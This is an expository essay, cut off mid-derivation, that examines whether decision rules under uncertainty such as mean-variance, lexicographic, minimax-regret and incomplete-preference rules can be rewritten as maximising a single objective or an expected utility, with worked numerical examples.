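# Can every rule for choosing under uncertainty be rewritten as maximising one objective?

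## The claim and what is needed to test it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcomes of its options are uncertain. A decision rule is a procedure that picks one of those options or ranks them. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the largest sum. There are many alternatives. Investors often rank assets by their average return minus a penalty for variance. Other rules rank options only by their worst outcome, by their median outcome, or by how much the agent would regret not having chosen differently.

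Suppose someone proposes ranking investments by mean return minus risk, because the average alone leaves risk out. A listener replies that this changes nothing of substance, since the investor still picks the option with the highest number. On this view there is still one objective, meaning a function that gives every option a number for the agent to maximise, and here it is a weighted mixture of return and safety. Oracle, the software company, takes this view in a manual on optimisation. It writes the investor's objective as mean return minus a constant times the standard deviation, and adds that this one function captures the whole relationship between return and risk.

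In the comments on *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader offers a bolder form of the answer, suggesting that an agent who is risk-averse about money in some unusual way is "really just maximizing the expected value of a non-obvious utility function". Other readers object that the theorem used to derive such utility functions has premises, and that an agent who violates a premise may not have a utility function of this kind. For example, an agent who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A has no such function.

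Oracle's remark sounds like the reader's, but only the reader's contains the word "expected", and most of the dispute depends on that word.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the example of a lottery with three prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. A menu is the set of options available in one choice. Given a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, the expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

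p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

If utility equals money, the example lottery has an expected utility of 180, its mean. If utility is the square root of money, its expected utility is about 13.02, which is the utility of receiving about $169.60 for certain. That amount is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that ranks equal to the lottery under a given rule.

Expected utility therefore accounts for risk, at least where money is concerned. Another LessWrong post, *VNM expected utility theory*, describes a person who will not stake $100 on a 10% chance of $1,000. For that person, the utility of $100 is higher than a tenth of the utility of $1,000 plus nine tenths of the utility of nothing, so no separate term for risk is needed. Fishburn (1988) recounts in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* that the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer applied square-root utility in 1728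 to a game that pays 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n. The game's mean payoff is infinite, yet most people would sell their place in it for a small sum. With square-root utility, the lowest price a player would accept is a little under $6.

Cramer's contemporary Daniel Bernoulli took utility to measure what a sum of money was worth to a person, independently of risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published the modern theory in 1944, instead derived the numbers from preferences among lotteries. Fishburn illustrates the difference with the amount whose utility is midway between those of $0 and $100. On Bernoulli's approach, it is the amount x for which a person prefers $100 to x as strongly as they prefer x to $0. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's, it is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as a coin flip between $0 and $100. The two amounts can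 differ. If the numbers come from choices, an observer can test whether an agent has a utility function of this kind by examining the pattern of its choices.

### The four axioms and their theorem

Write L ≽ M for "L is at least as good as M", and pL + (1 − p)N for the compound lottery that yields lottery L with chance p and lottery N otherwise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version the axioms are these, for all lotteries L, M and N:

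- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some p the compound pL + (1 − p)N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every p above 0 and up to 1.

The argument relies mainly on independence, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their order. *Why you must maximize expected utility* motivates it with a bet on a fair coin. A correct call of heads wins $10,000, a correct call of tails wins $100, and a wrong call earns $1 either way, so a sensible player calls heads. The example then adds a 3% chance that the game is cancelled and the player gets a consolation prize instead. The call affects neither the chance of cancellation nor the prize, so the new possibility seems to give no reason to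 switch to tails.

Some philosophers do not accept that this reasoning applies to every gamble. Doody, in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, reports Lara Buchak's argument that a rational agent may care about global features of a gamble, such as its minimum or its variance, whereas expected utility depends only on local ones. The minimum of a compound lottery depends on both of its branches, so an agent who cares about it may have a reason to reverse a preference between two lotteries when the same branch is added to both.

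Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique except for its unit and zero point, which can be changed just as they are when converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The proof, which Fishburn gives in full, starts with a good outcome and a bad one, say 100 and 0. For any lottery whose value lies between them, there is a probability p such that the agent finds the lottery as good as a chance p of 100, with 0 otherwise. This p can serve as the lottery's utility, because a better lottery has a higher p. Under independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its equivalent chance of 100 doesn't change the lottery's value. The only prizes left are then 100 and 0, and the overall chance of 100 is an expected utility, because it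 is the average of the chances that replaced the original prizes, weighted by those prizes' probabilities.

The theorem does not show that anyone has to satisfy the axioms. It also assumes the agent knows the probabilities, as *VNM expected utility theory* notes. The list of axioms varies by author. Johnstone and Lindley (2013) count five in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, while Fishburn uses three, combining completeness and transitivity into one ordering axiom. Fishburn also describes a variant by Herstein and Milnor that is useful for testing. It pairs a stronger continuity axiom with a weaker independence axiom, which requires only that two equally good lotteries stay equally good when each is mixed fifty-fifty with the same third lottery. A single pair that is no longer equally good after such a mix is enough to rule out expected utility.

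### Two ways of mixing gambles

The mixtures in the axioms are probability mixtures, in which a coin flip or some other chance device decides which gamble the agent plays. In a payoff mixture, the agent holds a share of each gamble at once, like an investor who puts two thirds of her money in one stock and a third in another. Johnstone and Lindley mention a betting-market product called the "mystery bet", in which the buyer agrees to receive, for example, a $10 bet on a random horse. This is a probability mixture of bets, whereas ten $1 bets, one on each of ten horses, would be a payoff mixture.

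A fifty-fifty gamble on 0 or 100 is itself a probability mixture of two sure things, 0 and 100. A payoff mixture of the same two, half a share in each, is a sure 50. Both have a mean of 50, but their variances are far apart. If an agent plays one gamble with chance α and another with chance 1 − α, where the gambles have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the variance of the mixture is

ασ₁² + (1 − α)σ₂² + α(1 − α)(μ₁ − μ₂)².

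Johnstone and Lindley highlight the last term, which comes from the distance between the means. For the 0-or-100 gamble, the first two terms are zero and the last is ¼ × 10,000 = 2,500, so all of the variance comes from the mixing.

A risk-averse maximiser of expected utility always prefers the portfolio to the coin flip between the same assets with the same weights. When utility rises ever more slowly with money, the utility of an average payoff exceeds the average of the separate utilities. For example, if utility is the square root of money, a certain payoff of 50 has a utility of about 7.07, while a coin flip between 0 and 100 has an expected utility of 5. Preferring diversification therefore does not violate independence, which concerns only probability mixtures. The "weighted mixture" in the claim about disguised objectives is a third kind, whose weights apply to goals such as return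 and safety rather than to gambles.

### Three meanings of "reduces to one objective"

The claim can mean (a) that some function ranks all the options. Any rule that assigns each option a number and picks the highest meets this condition, including mean minus a constant times variance. Oracle's remark requires nothing more. We can infer little from it about how the agent behaves, because the form of the function is still unrestricted.

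It can also mean (b) that the function is an expected utility with fixed weights, so that one utility function, or one set of trade-off weights, reproduces the rule's choices on every menu. The LessWrong reader's remark and the conclusion of *A fungibility theorem*, another LessWrong post, both require (b). The post concludes that an agent who satisfies the axioms and cares about several things, such as its own welfare and the welfare of all mammals, maximises the expectation of one weighted sum of those values.

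The weakest reading that still involves weights is (c), that each single choice fits some weighted mixture but the weights vary with the option or the menu. Take an agent with two goals who multiplies the expected score on the first by the expected score on the second and picks the highest product. If one menu offers scores of 4 and 4, or of 12 and 1, the products are 16 and 12, so the agent takes 4 and 4. A weighted sum gives the same choice only if the first goal has at most 3/11 of the weight. If another menu offers 4 and 4, or 1 and 12, the agent again takes 4 and 4, but a weighted sum gives that choice only if the first goal has at least 8/11 of the weight. The weights must therefore differ between the two menus, although the agent maximises the same function, the product, in both.

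A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* objected, in effect, that a procedure that strikes efficient compromises between values may match one weighted sum under one set of starting probabilities and a different sum under another, so no single sum reproduces the whole procedure. The question of whether a rule "is really one objective" therefore has up to three answers, which may differ. For the product rule, the answer is yes on (a), no on (b), and yes on (c) for these two menus.

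### Three rules that agree on one gamble

Three agents with different rules can all value the fifty-fifty gamble on 0 or 100 at 25, which shows how easily (b) can look true when it is false. The first maximises expected square-root utility and reports certainty equivalents. The second takes the mean minus 0.01 times the variance. The third uses risk-weighted expected utility with money as utility, squaring the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome before adding up the gains.

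The three agents also agree when the coin is biased. If 100 comes with chance p and 0 otherwise, the square-root agent has an expected utility of 10p, which is the utility of a sure 100p². The mean is 100p and the variance is 10,000p(1 − p), so the second agent values the gamble at 100p − 100p(1 − p), which is also 100p². The third multiplies 100 by p² and gets the same value. Since all three also value every sure amount at itself, they make the same choice from any menu of sure amounts and gambles on 0 or 100.

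| Rule | 0 or 100, fifty-fifty | 100 with chance p, otherwise 0 | 50 or 100, fifty-fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility (certainty equivalent) | 25 | 100p² | about 72.9 |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 25 | 100p² | 68.75 |
| Risk-weighted utility, probabilities squared | 25 | 100p² | 62.5 |

If the worse prize is raised from 0 to 50, the three agents choose differently. The square-root agent chooses the new gamble over a sure 70, while the other two take the 70. Only the risk-weighted agent would take a sure 65 over the gamble.

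An observer who worked out the agents' utilities only from gambles on 0 or 100, as the theorem's proof suggests, would ascribe the same square-root function to all three. The table settles (b) for two of them. Each agent finds a sure 50 exactly as good as a 70.7% chance of 100, because 100 × 0.707² is 50. Under independence, replacing the 50 in the last gamble with that chance should leave the gamble's value unchanged. The replacement gives an overall chance of about 85.4% of getting 100, which all three agents value at 72.9. Only the square-root agent gives the original gamble the same value. For the other two, the sure 50 and the 70.7% chance of 100 are no longer equally good once each is mixed fifty-fifty with a sure 100. No expected utility therefore reproduces these two agents' choices on all gambles, and the three objectives differ even though they agree on every gamble on 0 or 100.

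The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example of the same problem. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys every cup equally but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a chance at something very valuable. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, but for different reasons.

To test a given rule, we first check whether it ranks options at all. If it does, we look for fixed weights, with mean minus variance as the first case. If there are none, we ask what family of weights the rule draws on instead, and whether the weights behind one choice predict the next choice. We then check whether a richer description of the outcomes restores expected utility, and whether the objective still works over a sequence of choices. We need these answers before we can say what a rational agent should make of the result.

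## Checking whether the rule ranks options at all

An objective v reproduces a rule if the agent finds x at least as good as y exactly when v(x) ≥ v(y). If the rule is to maximise mean minus variance, then mean minus variance is such a function. If the rule is stated in words, or we know only the agent's choices, we need to know when such a function exists.

### The conditions for a function

A rule that maximises one numerical objective must rank options completely and transitively. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if x is at least as large as y and y is at least as large as z, then x is at least as large as z.

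The two conditions are sufficient if we can write the options in a list, even an endless one. We give the first option on the list a weight of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on, and define v(x) as the total weight of all the options the agent finds worse than x. If x is better than y, everything worse than y is also worse than x, and y itself counts towards v(x) but not v(y), so v(x) is larger. If x and y are equally good, the same options are worse than each, so v(x) = v(y).

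No list contains every gamble on 0 or 100, however, since there is one for each probability between 0 and 1. Sets of this size need a further condition, continuity. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Debreu (1983), citing his papers of 1954 and 1964, stated that a continuous utility function exists if and only if the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is at least as good as x is closed. "Closed" means that if options x₁, x₂, … approach x, options y₁, y₂, … approach y, and each yₙ is at least as good as its xₙ, then y is at least as good as x. Debreu was writing about bundles of goods, but a lottery over a fixed set of prizes is also a point in space, with the probabilities as its coordinates.

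The proof uses the list again. The list can't contain every lottery, but it can contain those whose probabilities are fractions, and these come as close as we like to any other lottery. If x is better than y, continuity ensures that gradually shifting probability from y to x passes through lotteries strictly between them in rank. All lotteries close enough to those also rank between x and y, so some listed lottery z is worse than x and better than y. This z counts towards v(x) but not towards v(y), so the totals still rank x above y. Making v continuous takes another step, and Debreu repaired a gap in that step in 1964.

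### How little a ranking shows

The function v only determines an order. Its cube would give the same order, as would any other transformation that keeps larger numbers larger.

Rules very unlike expected utility pass this test, and some don't meet Debreu's conditions. One rule ranks gambles by their median payoff, using the lower value when there are two medians. When the chance of winning 100 rather than 0 rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from 0 to 100, so the ranking is not continuous. The median is still a function that reproduces the ranking, because continuity helps guarantee that such a function exists but is not necessary for one. The worst-case rule is also discontinuous, since a one-in-a-million chance of 0 lowers the value of a gamble from 100 to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the Hurwicz criterion, which also gives a complete ranking. It scores each option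 by a weighted average of its lowest and highest utility, with a weight that represents the agent's optimism.

None of these needs to be an expected utility. An agent who follows the worst-case rule prefers a sure 100 to a sure 50, but finds them equally good once each is mixed fifty-fifty with a sure 0. An agent who follows the median rule finds a sure 100 and a 60% chance of 100 equally good, because both have a median of 100. Once each is mixed fifty-fifty with a 30% chance of 100, the overall chances of 100 become 65% and 45%, so the medians are 100 and 0 and the agent prefers the first. Both rules violate independence, as mean minus variance did in the comparison of the three agents, so for them the answer is yes on (a) and no on (b).

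### Ruin first, then the mean

Suppose an investor follows the rule "first minimise the chance of ruin, then maximise the mean". Such rules are called lexicographic because they work like dictionary order. The mean matters only between options with the same chance of ruin, just as the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. The rule ranks every pair of options and never produces a cycle, but if the chance of ruin can vary continuously, no single objective function reproduces its ranking.

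The argument goes back to Debreu. Suppose a function v reproduces the rule. For each ruin chance r below 1, take two options with that ruin chance, one with a mean of 0 and one with a mean of 100. The second ranks higher, so v assigns it a larger number, and there is a fraction between the two numbers. The gaps for different ruin chances cannot overlap, because both options with the lower ruin chance rank above both options with the higher one. Each ruin chance therefore needs a different fraction. But all the fractions fit into one endless list and the ruin chances do not, so there are too few fractions and v cannot exist.

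*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a paper on planning robot movements under several costs, concludes that no choice of weights on continuous costs guarantees the lexicographically best path. This is because no single number can keep pairs of continuous costs in lexicographic order. The paper attributes the result to a real-valued function having insufficient "bandwidth" for more than one continuous cost, which is a little loose, since one number can store two costs, for example by interleaving their digits.

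On a grid the difficulty disappears. Let ruin chances come in steps of 0.01, let means lie between 0 and 100, and score each option by

mean − w × (chance of ruin).

Each extra 0.01 of ruin probability lowers the objective by 0.01w, and a higher mean can raise it by at most 100. Any w above 10,000 therefore reproduces the rule exactly. At w = 10,000, an option with a 5% chance of ruin and a mean of 0 ties with one that has a 6% chance and a mean of 100. If ruin probabilities can differ by steps of 0.001, w must exceed 100,000. An agent with w = 20,000 would accept a rise in the chance of ruin from 5% to 5.1% if it raised the mean from 0 to 100, which the original rule forbids. The required w grows without limit as the steps shrink towards zero.

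The score on the grid is even an expected utility. Its utility function is money, minus w if the outcome is ruin, and its weights are the same for every menu drawn from the grid. Emelichev and Kravtsov (1995), in *Lexicographic optima in the multicriteria discrete optimization problem*, proved the related result that for any finite set of options, some weighted sum of the criteria yields each lexicographic optimum. But if menus can contain chances of ruin that are arbitrarily close together, the weights have to change with the menu, so only sense (c) remains.

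Trying to repair the rule by treating ruin chances less than one percentage point apart as equal makes it worse, because the agent's preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose A has a ruin chance of 5% and a mean of 10, B has 5.6% and 20, and C has 6.2% and 30. The agent prefers B to A and C to B for their higher means, but A to C for its lower ruin chance. Rounding every ruin chance to the nearest whole percentage avoids the cycle, because it again limits ruin chances to a grid of fixed values.

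Off the grid, the original rule still satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. It fails only von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. The rule ranks a sure 50 between a sure 100 and certain ruin, but no mixture of those two extremes is exactly as good as the sure 50, because any chance of ruin makes the mixture worse and removing that chance leaves a sure 100. Melvin Hausner extended expected utility theory to such cases, and *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the representation, in which each lottery has a list of expected utilities that the agent compares in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to Markov decision processes, which model repeated choices where each action affects the next situation. It gives a condition under which no single numerical reward captures the agent's preferences.

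Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, went further and used such lists to represent transitive orderings, whatever the options are. The investor's rule can therefore be represented by two objectives in a fixed order of priority, though not by a single objective.

### Regret depends on the menu

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, requires no probabilities. An option's regret in a given state of the world is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available on the menu in that state. The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

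An agent chooses between two options, f = (10, 0) and g = (4, 5), where the numbers are the payoffs in two possible states. The best payoff is 10 in the first state and 5 in the second, so f has regrets of 0 and 5 and g has regrets of 6 and 0. The agent picks f. Adding a third option, h = (0, 12), raises the best payoff in the second state to 12.

| Option | Payoffs | Largest regret, menu of f and g | Largest regret, menu of f, g and h |
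|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10, 0 | 5 | 12 |
| g | 4, 5 | 6 | 7 |
| h | 0, 12 | not on the menu | 10 |

The agent switches from f to g, although neither has changed and the agent doesn't choose h. No fixed function of the options can produce both choices, because it would have to give f a higher number than g for the first and a lower one for the second. When offered only two options, the agent picks h over f, h over g and f over g, so the option it picks from all three, g, is the one that loses both of its pairwise contests.

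The agent still maximises something on each menu, namely minus the largest regret, but an option's value changes with the menu. The value of g is −6 on one menu and −7 on the other, and the value of f goes from −5 to −12. If we allow the function to change with the menu, every procedure has an objective, since we can give a 1 to whatever the agent picks and a 0 to everything else. Sense (a) is therefore informative only if the function depends on the option alone.

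Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, published a version that uses probabilities in 1982, under the name of regret theory. In Loomes and Sugden's form, the agent compares x with y state by state. Write dᵢ for the utility of x minus the utility of y in state i, and pᵢ for the state's probability. The agent prefers x if

p₁Q(d₁) + … + pₙQ(dₙ) > 0,

where Q is an increasing function with Q(−d) = −Q(d). If Q(d) = d, the sum is the difference between two expected utilities, and the theory reduces to the standard one. An agent who is averse to regret has a Q that gives large differences more than proportional weight.

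Such an agent can go round in a circle. Suppose that utility equals money, that Q squares each difference and keeps its sign, and that three states are equally likely:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| b | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| c | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Option a falls short of b by 10 in two states and exceeds it by 20 in the third. The sum is (−100 − 100 + 400)/3, or about 67, so the agent prefers a to b. The same calculation puts b above c and c above a. Minimax regret gives the same cycle when the agent faces the options in pairs.

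Each of the three options pays 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability, so they are identical as lotteries. Any rule that depends only on outcomes and their probabilities must treat them as equally good, whereas regret theory also depends on which payoffs occur together. Loomes and Sugden did not consider the cycles a mistake, and argued that an agent who expects to feel regret may rationally take it into account. Fishburn devotes two chapters of his book to utility theories without transitivity. These theories assign a number to each pair of options rather than to each option, so the numbers need not produce a ranking.

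### Gaps in preference

An agent may also decline to rank two options. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. Someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles. She prefers neither making the trade nor keeping what she has.

This could be indifference or a gap in Mira's preferences. The small-improvement test distinguishes them by making one option slightly better, by an amount the agent cares about, and asking again. If Mira had been indifferent, a fifth matchstick would have made her prefer the trade. She prefers five matchsticks to four, but she still can't choose between the five-matchstick trade and her present holdings, so her preferences have a gap.

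No single function can reproduce this pattern. If neither the four-matchstick trade nor the present holdings is better, the function must assign them the same number. The five-matchstick trade is better than the four-matchstick one, so its number must be higher than both. That implies that Mira prefers the five-matchstick trade to her present holdings, which she does not.

The test works only if the agent notices the improvement, so we should check that it prefers the improved option to the original. The test also cannot distinguish a gap in the ranking from ignorance of which option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who hold that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that people in Mira's position just do not know which is the case. On their view, she could assign probabilities to the possible rankings and maximise expected utility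 as usual.

If the gap is real, a set of utility functions can represent it. The agent prefers x to y only when every function in the set gives x the higher expected utility. Two functions are enough for Mira. In the first, a marble is worth three matchsticks, and in the second, a matchstick is worth three marbles. If the less valuable item is worth 1 in each, the four-matchstick trade is worth −2 on the first function and +10 on the second. A fifth matchstick changes these to −1 and +13, which still have opposite signs. With seven matchsticks, both values are positive and she accepts.

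In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that such a set exists for any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness. The result requires the prizes to form a compact metric space, such as all amounts of money between two fixed limits. The set is also unique in a precise sense.

A defender of the single objective might prefer a weaker result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that incomplete preferences over lotteries have at least one utility function that gives x a higher expected utility than y whenever the agent prefers x to y. But x can also have the higher expected utility when the agent has no preference. For Mira, the sum of the two functions is one such utility function, and it counts marbles and matchsticks equally. It puts the four-matchstick trade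 8 points above her present holdings, so it adds preferences that she lacks.

Some gaps in a ranking can be represented without a set of functions. A coffee drinker may be unable to taste a single extra grain of sugar and still prefer none to a thousand grains. One function with a threshold can represent this, if the drinker prefers one cup to another only when its value is higher by more than a fixed amount. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) gives conditions for representing preferences over lotteries by intervals of utility, so that the agent prefers one lottery to another when its interval lies wholly above the other's.

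Intervals don't work for Mira, however. The interval for five matchsticks would have to lie above the one for four, and the interval for her present holdings would have to overlap both, so it would cover the gap between them. If we added one matchstick to her holdings, their new interval would lie above the old one and therefore above the interval for the four-matchstick trade. But her two utility functions still don't rank the enlarged holdings against that trade.

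Mira has no complete ranking, so she needs a further rule to choose. Under Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, she may take any option that is best according to at least one function in the set. Each choice then maximises a utility function in the set, but the function may differ between menus, as in sense (c). Aumann's more permissive rule allows any option unless some other option beats it on every function. If one function ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, this rule allows B, although neither function ranks B first.

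Gambles add a complication. Lederman offers Mira a coin flip. On heads she trades two marbles for four matchsticks, and on tails she trades two matchsticks for four marbles. She prefers neither trade to keeping what she has. Yet each of her two functions gives one trade a value of −2 and the other +10, an average of +4, so the set of functions implies that she prefers the coin flip to keeping what she has.

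The result does not depend on these particular functions. Lederman assumes that Mira is indifferent to a fair gamble on matchsticks alone, or on marbles alone. By independence, she is then indifferent between her present holdings and rolling a four-sided die whose faces win her four matchsticks, lose her four matchsticks, win her four marbles and lose her four marbles. Adding four marbles to the face that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the face that loses marbles, makes the die better than her holdings. Two faces now win her four matchsticks and lose her either zero or four marbles, an average loss of two. The other two win her four marbles, with an average loss of two matchsticks. By the same assumptions, the improved die is as good as the coin flip.

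Lederman finds the preference for the flip bizarre in someone who does not value coin flips in themselves, because nothing that person could win explains it. One response is to accept that a person may prefer a gamble without preferring any of its prizes. Another is to give up independence, and with it the representation by a set of expected utilities. Lederman also considers the conclusion that rational preferences must be complete.

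## Testing mean minus variance for fixed weights

The mean-variance rule gives a lottery the score μ − λσ², where μ is its mean, σ² is its variance, and λ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the agent dislikes variance. The answer to (a) is yes, as it is for any rule that picks the highest score. The comparison of the three agents already ruled out (b) for λ = 0.01. The rule fails (b) because of how variance depends on probabilities, and this affects every positive λ.

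### The square of the mean

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If an agent plays L with probability α and M otherwise, the expected utility of the compound lottery is α times that of L plus (1 − α) times that of M.

Variance is the mean of the squared payoffs minus the square of the mean. Writing E for an average and x for the payoff, the score is therefore

μ − λE[x²] + λμ².

The first two terms are linear in probabilities, but the third multiplies probabilities by each other. For a prize of 100 with chance p and λ = 0.01, the first two terms cancel, leaving only the third, which equals the 100p² in the earlier table.

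The score can also be written as an average over pairs. Draw two payoffs, x and y, independently from the same lottery, and average

(x + y)/2 − (λ/2)(x − y)².

The first part averages to μ. The squared gap between two independent draws averages to twice the variance, so the second part averages to −λσ². This rule assigns a number to each pair of outcomes, whereas expected utility assigns one to each single outcome. In the fifty-fifty gamble on 0 or 100, the pair (0, 0) gets 0, the pair (100, 100) gets 100, and a pair with one of each gets 50 − 50 = 0. The pair (100, 100) comes up a quarter of the time and all other pairs get 0, so the score is 25.

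Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991) studied all rules of this form in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* and called them quadratic in probabilities. Expected utility is the special case in which the number for a pair is the average of the two payoffs' utilities. The class also includes the product of two expected utilities, like the product rule for an agent with two goals. If the number for a pair is the smaller of the two payoffs, the rule is the risk-weighted one in the earlier table. Except under expected utility, choices determine the numbers for pairs up to the choice of zero and unit, just as they determine utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

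If an agent finds L and M equally good, independence implies that any mixture of the two is as good as L. Under a quadratic rule, a mixture may be better or worse than L, but a 30% chance of L and a 70% chance of M is always as good as a 70% chance of L and a 30% chance of M. Chew and colleagues call this mixture symmetry. For example, a mean-variance agent with λ = 0.01 finds a sure 25 and the 0-or-100 gamble equally good, and gives either of their 30–70 mixtures a score of about 23.69.

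The mean-variance agent always dislikes such mixing if the two lotteries have different means. People don't seem to like or dislike it so consistently. Chew and colleagues describe an experiment by Chew and Waller with 56 observations. When the outcomes were 0, 40 and 100, 32% of the choice patterns showed a liking for mixing and none showed a dislike. When the outcomes were −100, −40 and 0, 21% showed a dislike and 11% a liking. The evidence is weak, since such patterns were no more common overall than chance would produce.

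### The independence test

We can use the tie between a sure 25 and the 0-or-100 gamble as a direct test by mixing each option fifty-fifty with the same sure amount and recalculating the scores with λ = 0.01.

| Mixed fifty-fifty with | Sure 25 | 0 or 100, fifty-fifty |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 25 | 25 |
| a sure 0 | 10.94 | 6.25 |
| a sure 100 | 48.44 | 56.25 |

In the second row, for example, the sure 25 becomes a coin flip between 25 and 0, with a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 156.25, so its score is 12.5 − 1.56. The gamble becomes a 25% chance of 100, with a mean of 25 and a variance of 1,875, so its score is 25 − 18.75.

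Suppose a utility function u reproduced these choices. The tie in the first row requires u(25) to equal the average of u(0) and u(100). The second row requires u(25) to be higher than that average, and the third requires it to be lower. No function can satisfy all three conditions, so the answer to (b) is no.

The formula for the variance of a mixture explains the reversal. Mixing a lottery of mean μ fifty-fifty with a sure amount c gives half the lottery's score, plus half of c, minus (λ/4)(μ − c)². The two options have the same score, so only the last term separates them, and it grows with the distance between c and the option's mean. The gamble's mean is 50, so the term subtracts more from the gamble than from the sure 25 when c is 0, and more from the sure 25 when c is 100. The same term can make the agent abandon its own plans over a sequence of choices.

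Replacing the variance with the standard deviation, as in Oracle's formula, does not help. With a penalty of half the standard deviation, the sure 25 and the gamble again tie at 25. When each is mixed with a sure 0, the sure 25 scores 6.25 and the gamble scores 3.35. When each is mixed with a sure 100, the scores are 43.75 and 53.35.

The difficulty is that the rule measures spread from the mean, which changes with the lottery. If m is the mean of the option the agent picks, that option has the highest expected utility on its menu under the utility function x − λ(x − m)², so the answer on (c) is yes. The rule can therefore be read as scoring each lottery by its highest expected utility across a family of such functions, one for each value of m. If the agent instead measures spread from a fixed target, one utility function covers every menu.

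The investment newsletter Systematically Biased, in *Beyond Mean-Variance Optimization*, discusses semivariance, a risk measure that can work this way. It averages the squared shortfalls below a benchmark, such as the risk-free return, and ignores everything above it. With a fixed benchmark, mean minus λ times semivariance is an expected utility, where the utility of a payoff is the payoff minus λ times its squared shortfall. If the benchmark is each lottery's own mean, the rule violates independence again. Two investors who both say they trade return against risk can therefore get different answers on (b).

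### When more money lowers the score

A fifty-fifty gamble on 0 or 120 has a mean of 60 and a variance of 3,600, so it scores 24 with λ = 0.01. The 0-or-100 gamble scores 25, so the agent prefers it. But if the same coin decides both gambles, the 0-or-120 gamble pays 20 more on heads and the same on tails. One option dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some, so the agent has chosen a dominated option.

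A free ticket with a 1% chance of winning 200 is a more extreme case. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 396, so its score is −1.96. The agent would pay 1.95 to avoid owning the ticket, even though the ticket cannot lose money.

Raising a payoff x slightly, in a state with probability p, changes the score by p(1 − 2λ(x − μ)) per unit. The score falls if x exceeds the mean μ by more than 1/(2λ), which is 50 when λ = 0.01. In the 0-or-100 gamble, the prize is already 50 above the mean, so any increase in the prize lowers the score. A theorem by Chew and colleagues shows that a quadratic rule respects dominance only if the number it assigns to each pair of payoffs never falls when either payoff rises. Mean minus variance meets this condition only on a range of payoffs no wider than 1/(2λ), so an agent with λ = 0.01 is guaranteed to respect dominance only if all payoffs lie within 50 of one another.

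Maccheroni, Marinacci, Rustichini and Taboga proposed a repair in 2009. Wang, Chen and colleagues repeat their example in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024). Four states are equally likely and λ is 1. Lottery f pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and g pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The mean-variance rule scores f at 1.25 and g at about 0.56. The repaired rule ignores the part of each payoff above a ceiling, which it sets so that the highest remaining payoff is at most 1/(2λ) above the new mean. Here the ceiling is 2.5 for both lotteries, and both score 1.625.

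For the agent with λ = 0.01, the repaired rule cuts the 120 payoff to 100, so the two coin gambles tie at 25. The free ticket now scores about 0.25, and the agent accepts it. The rule works as if the agent could throw away money before calculating the score.

The repaired rule still scores some options equally when one clearly pays more. Wang and colleagues object that an agent who faces such a choice repeatedly should always take the better option. Their own rule gives extra money at least a minimum value in every state. If that minimum is half a unit of score for each unit of expected payoff, the coin gambles on 100 and 120 score 31.25 and 36.25. Wang and colleagues found that the original rule, the repaired one and their own can lead to clearly different portfolios in a single period. With continuous trading, all three lead to the same portfolio under certain conditions.

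Maccheroni and colleagues' repair does not restore independence. When each option is mixed with a sure 0, the sure 25 has a repaired score of 10.94 and the 0-or-100 gamble has 8.33. When each is mixed with a sure 100, the scores are still 48.44 and 56.25, so the order reverses as before.

### Where the rule agrees with expected utility

Quadratic utility is the usual defence of mean-variance analysis. Let u(x) = 2ax − x², which rises until x = a and then falls. Since E[x²] = σ² + μ², its expectation is

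2aμ − μ² − σ².

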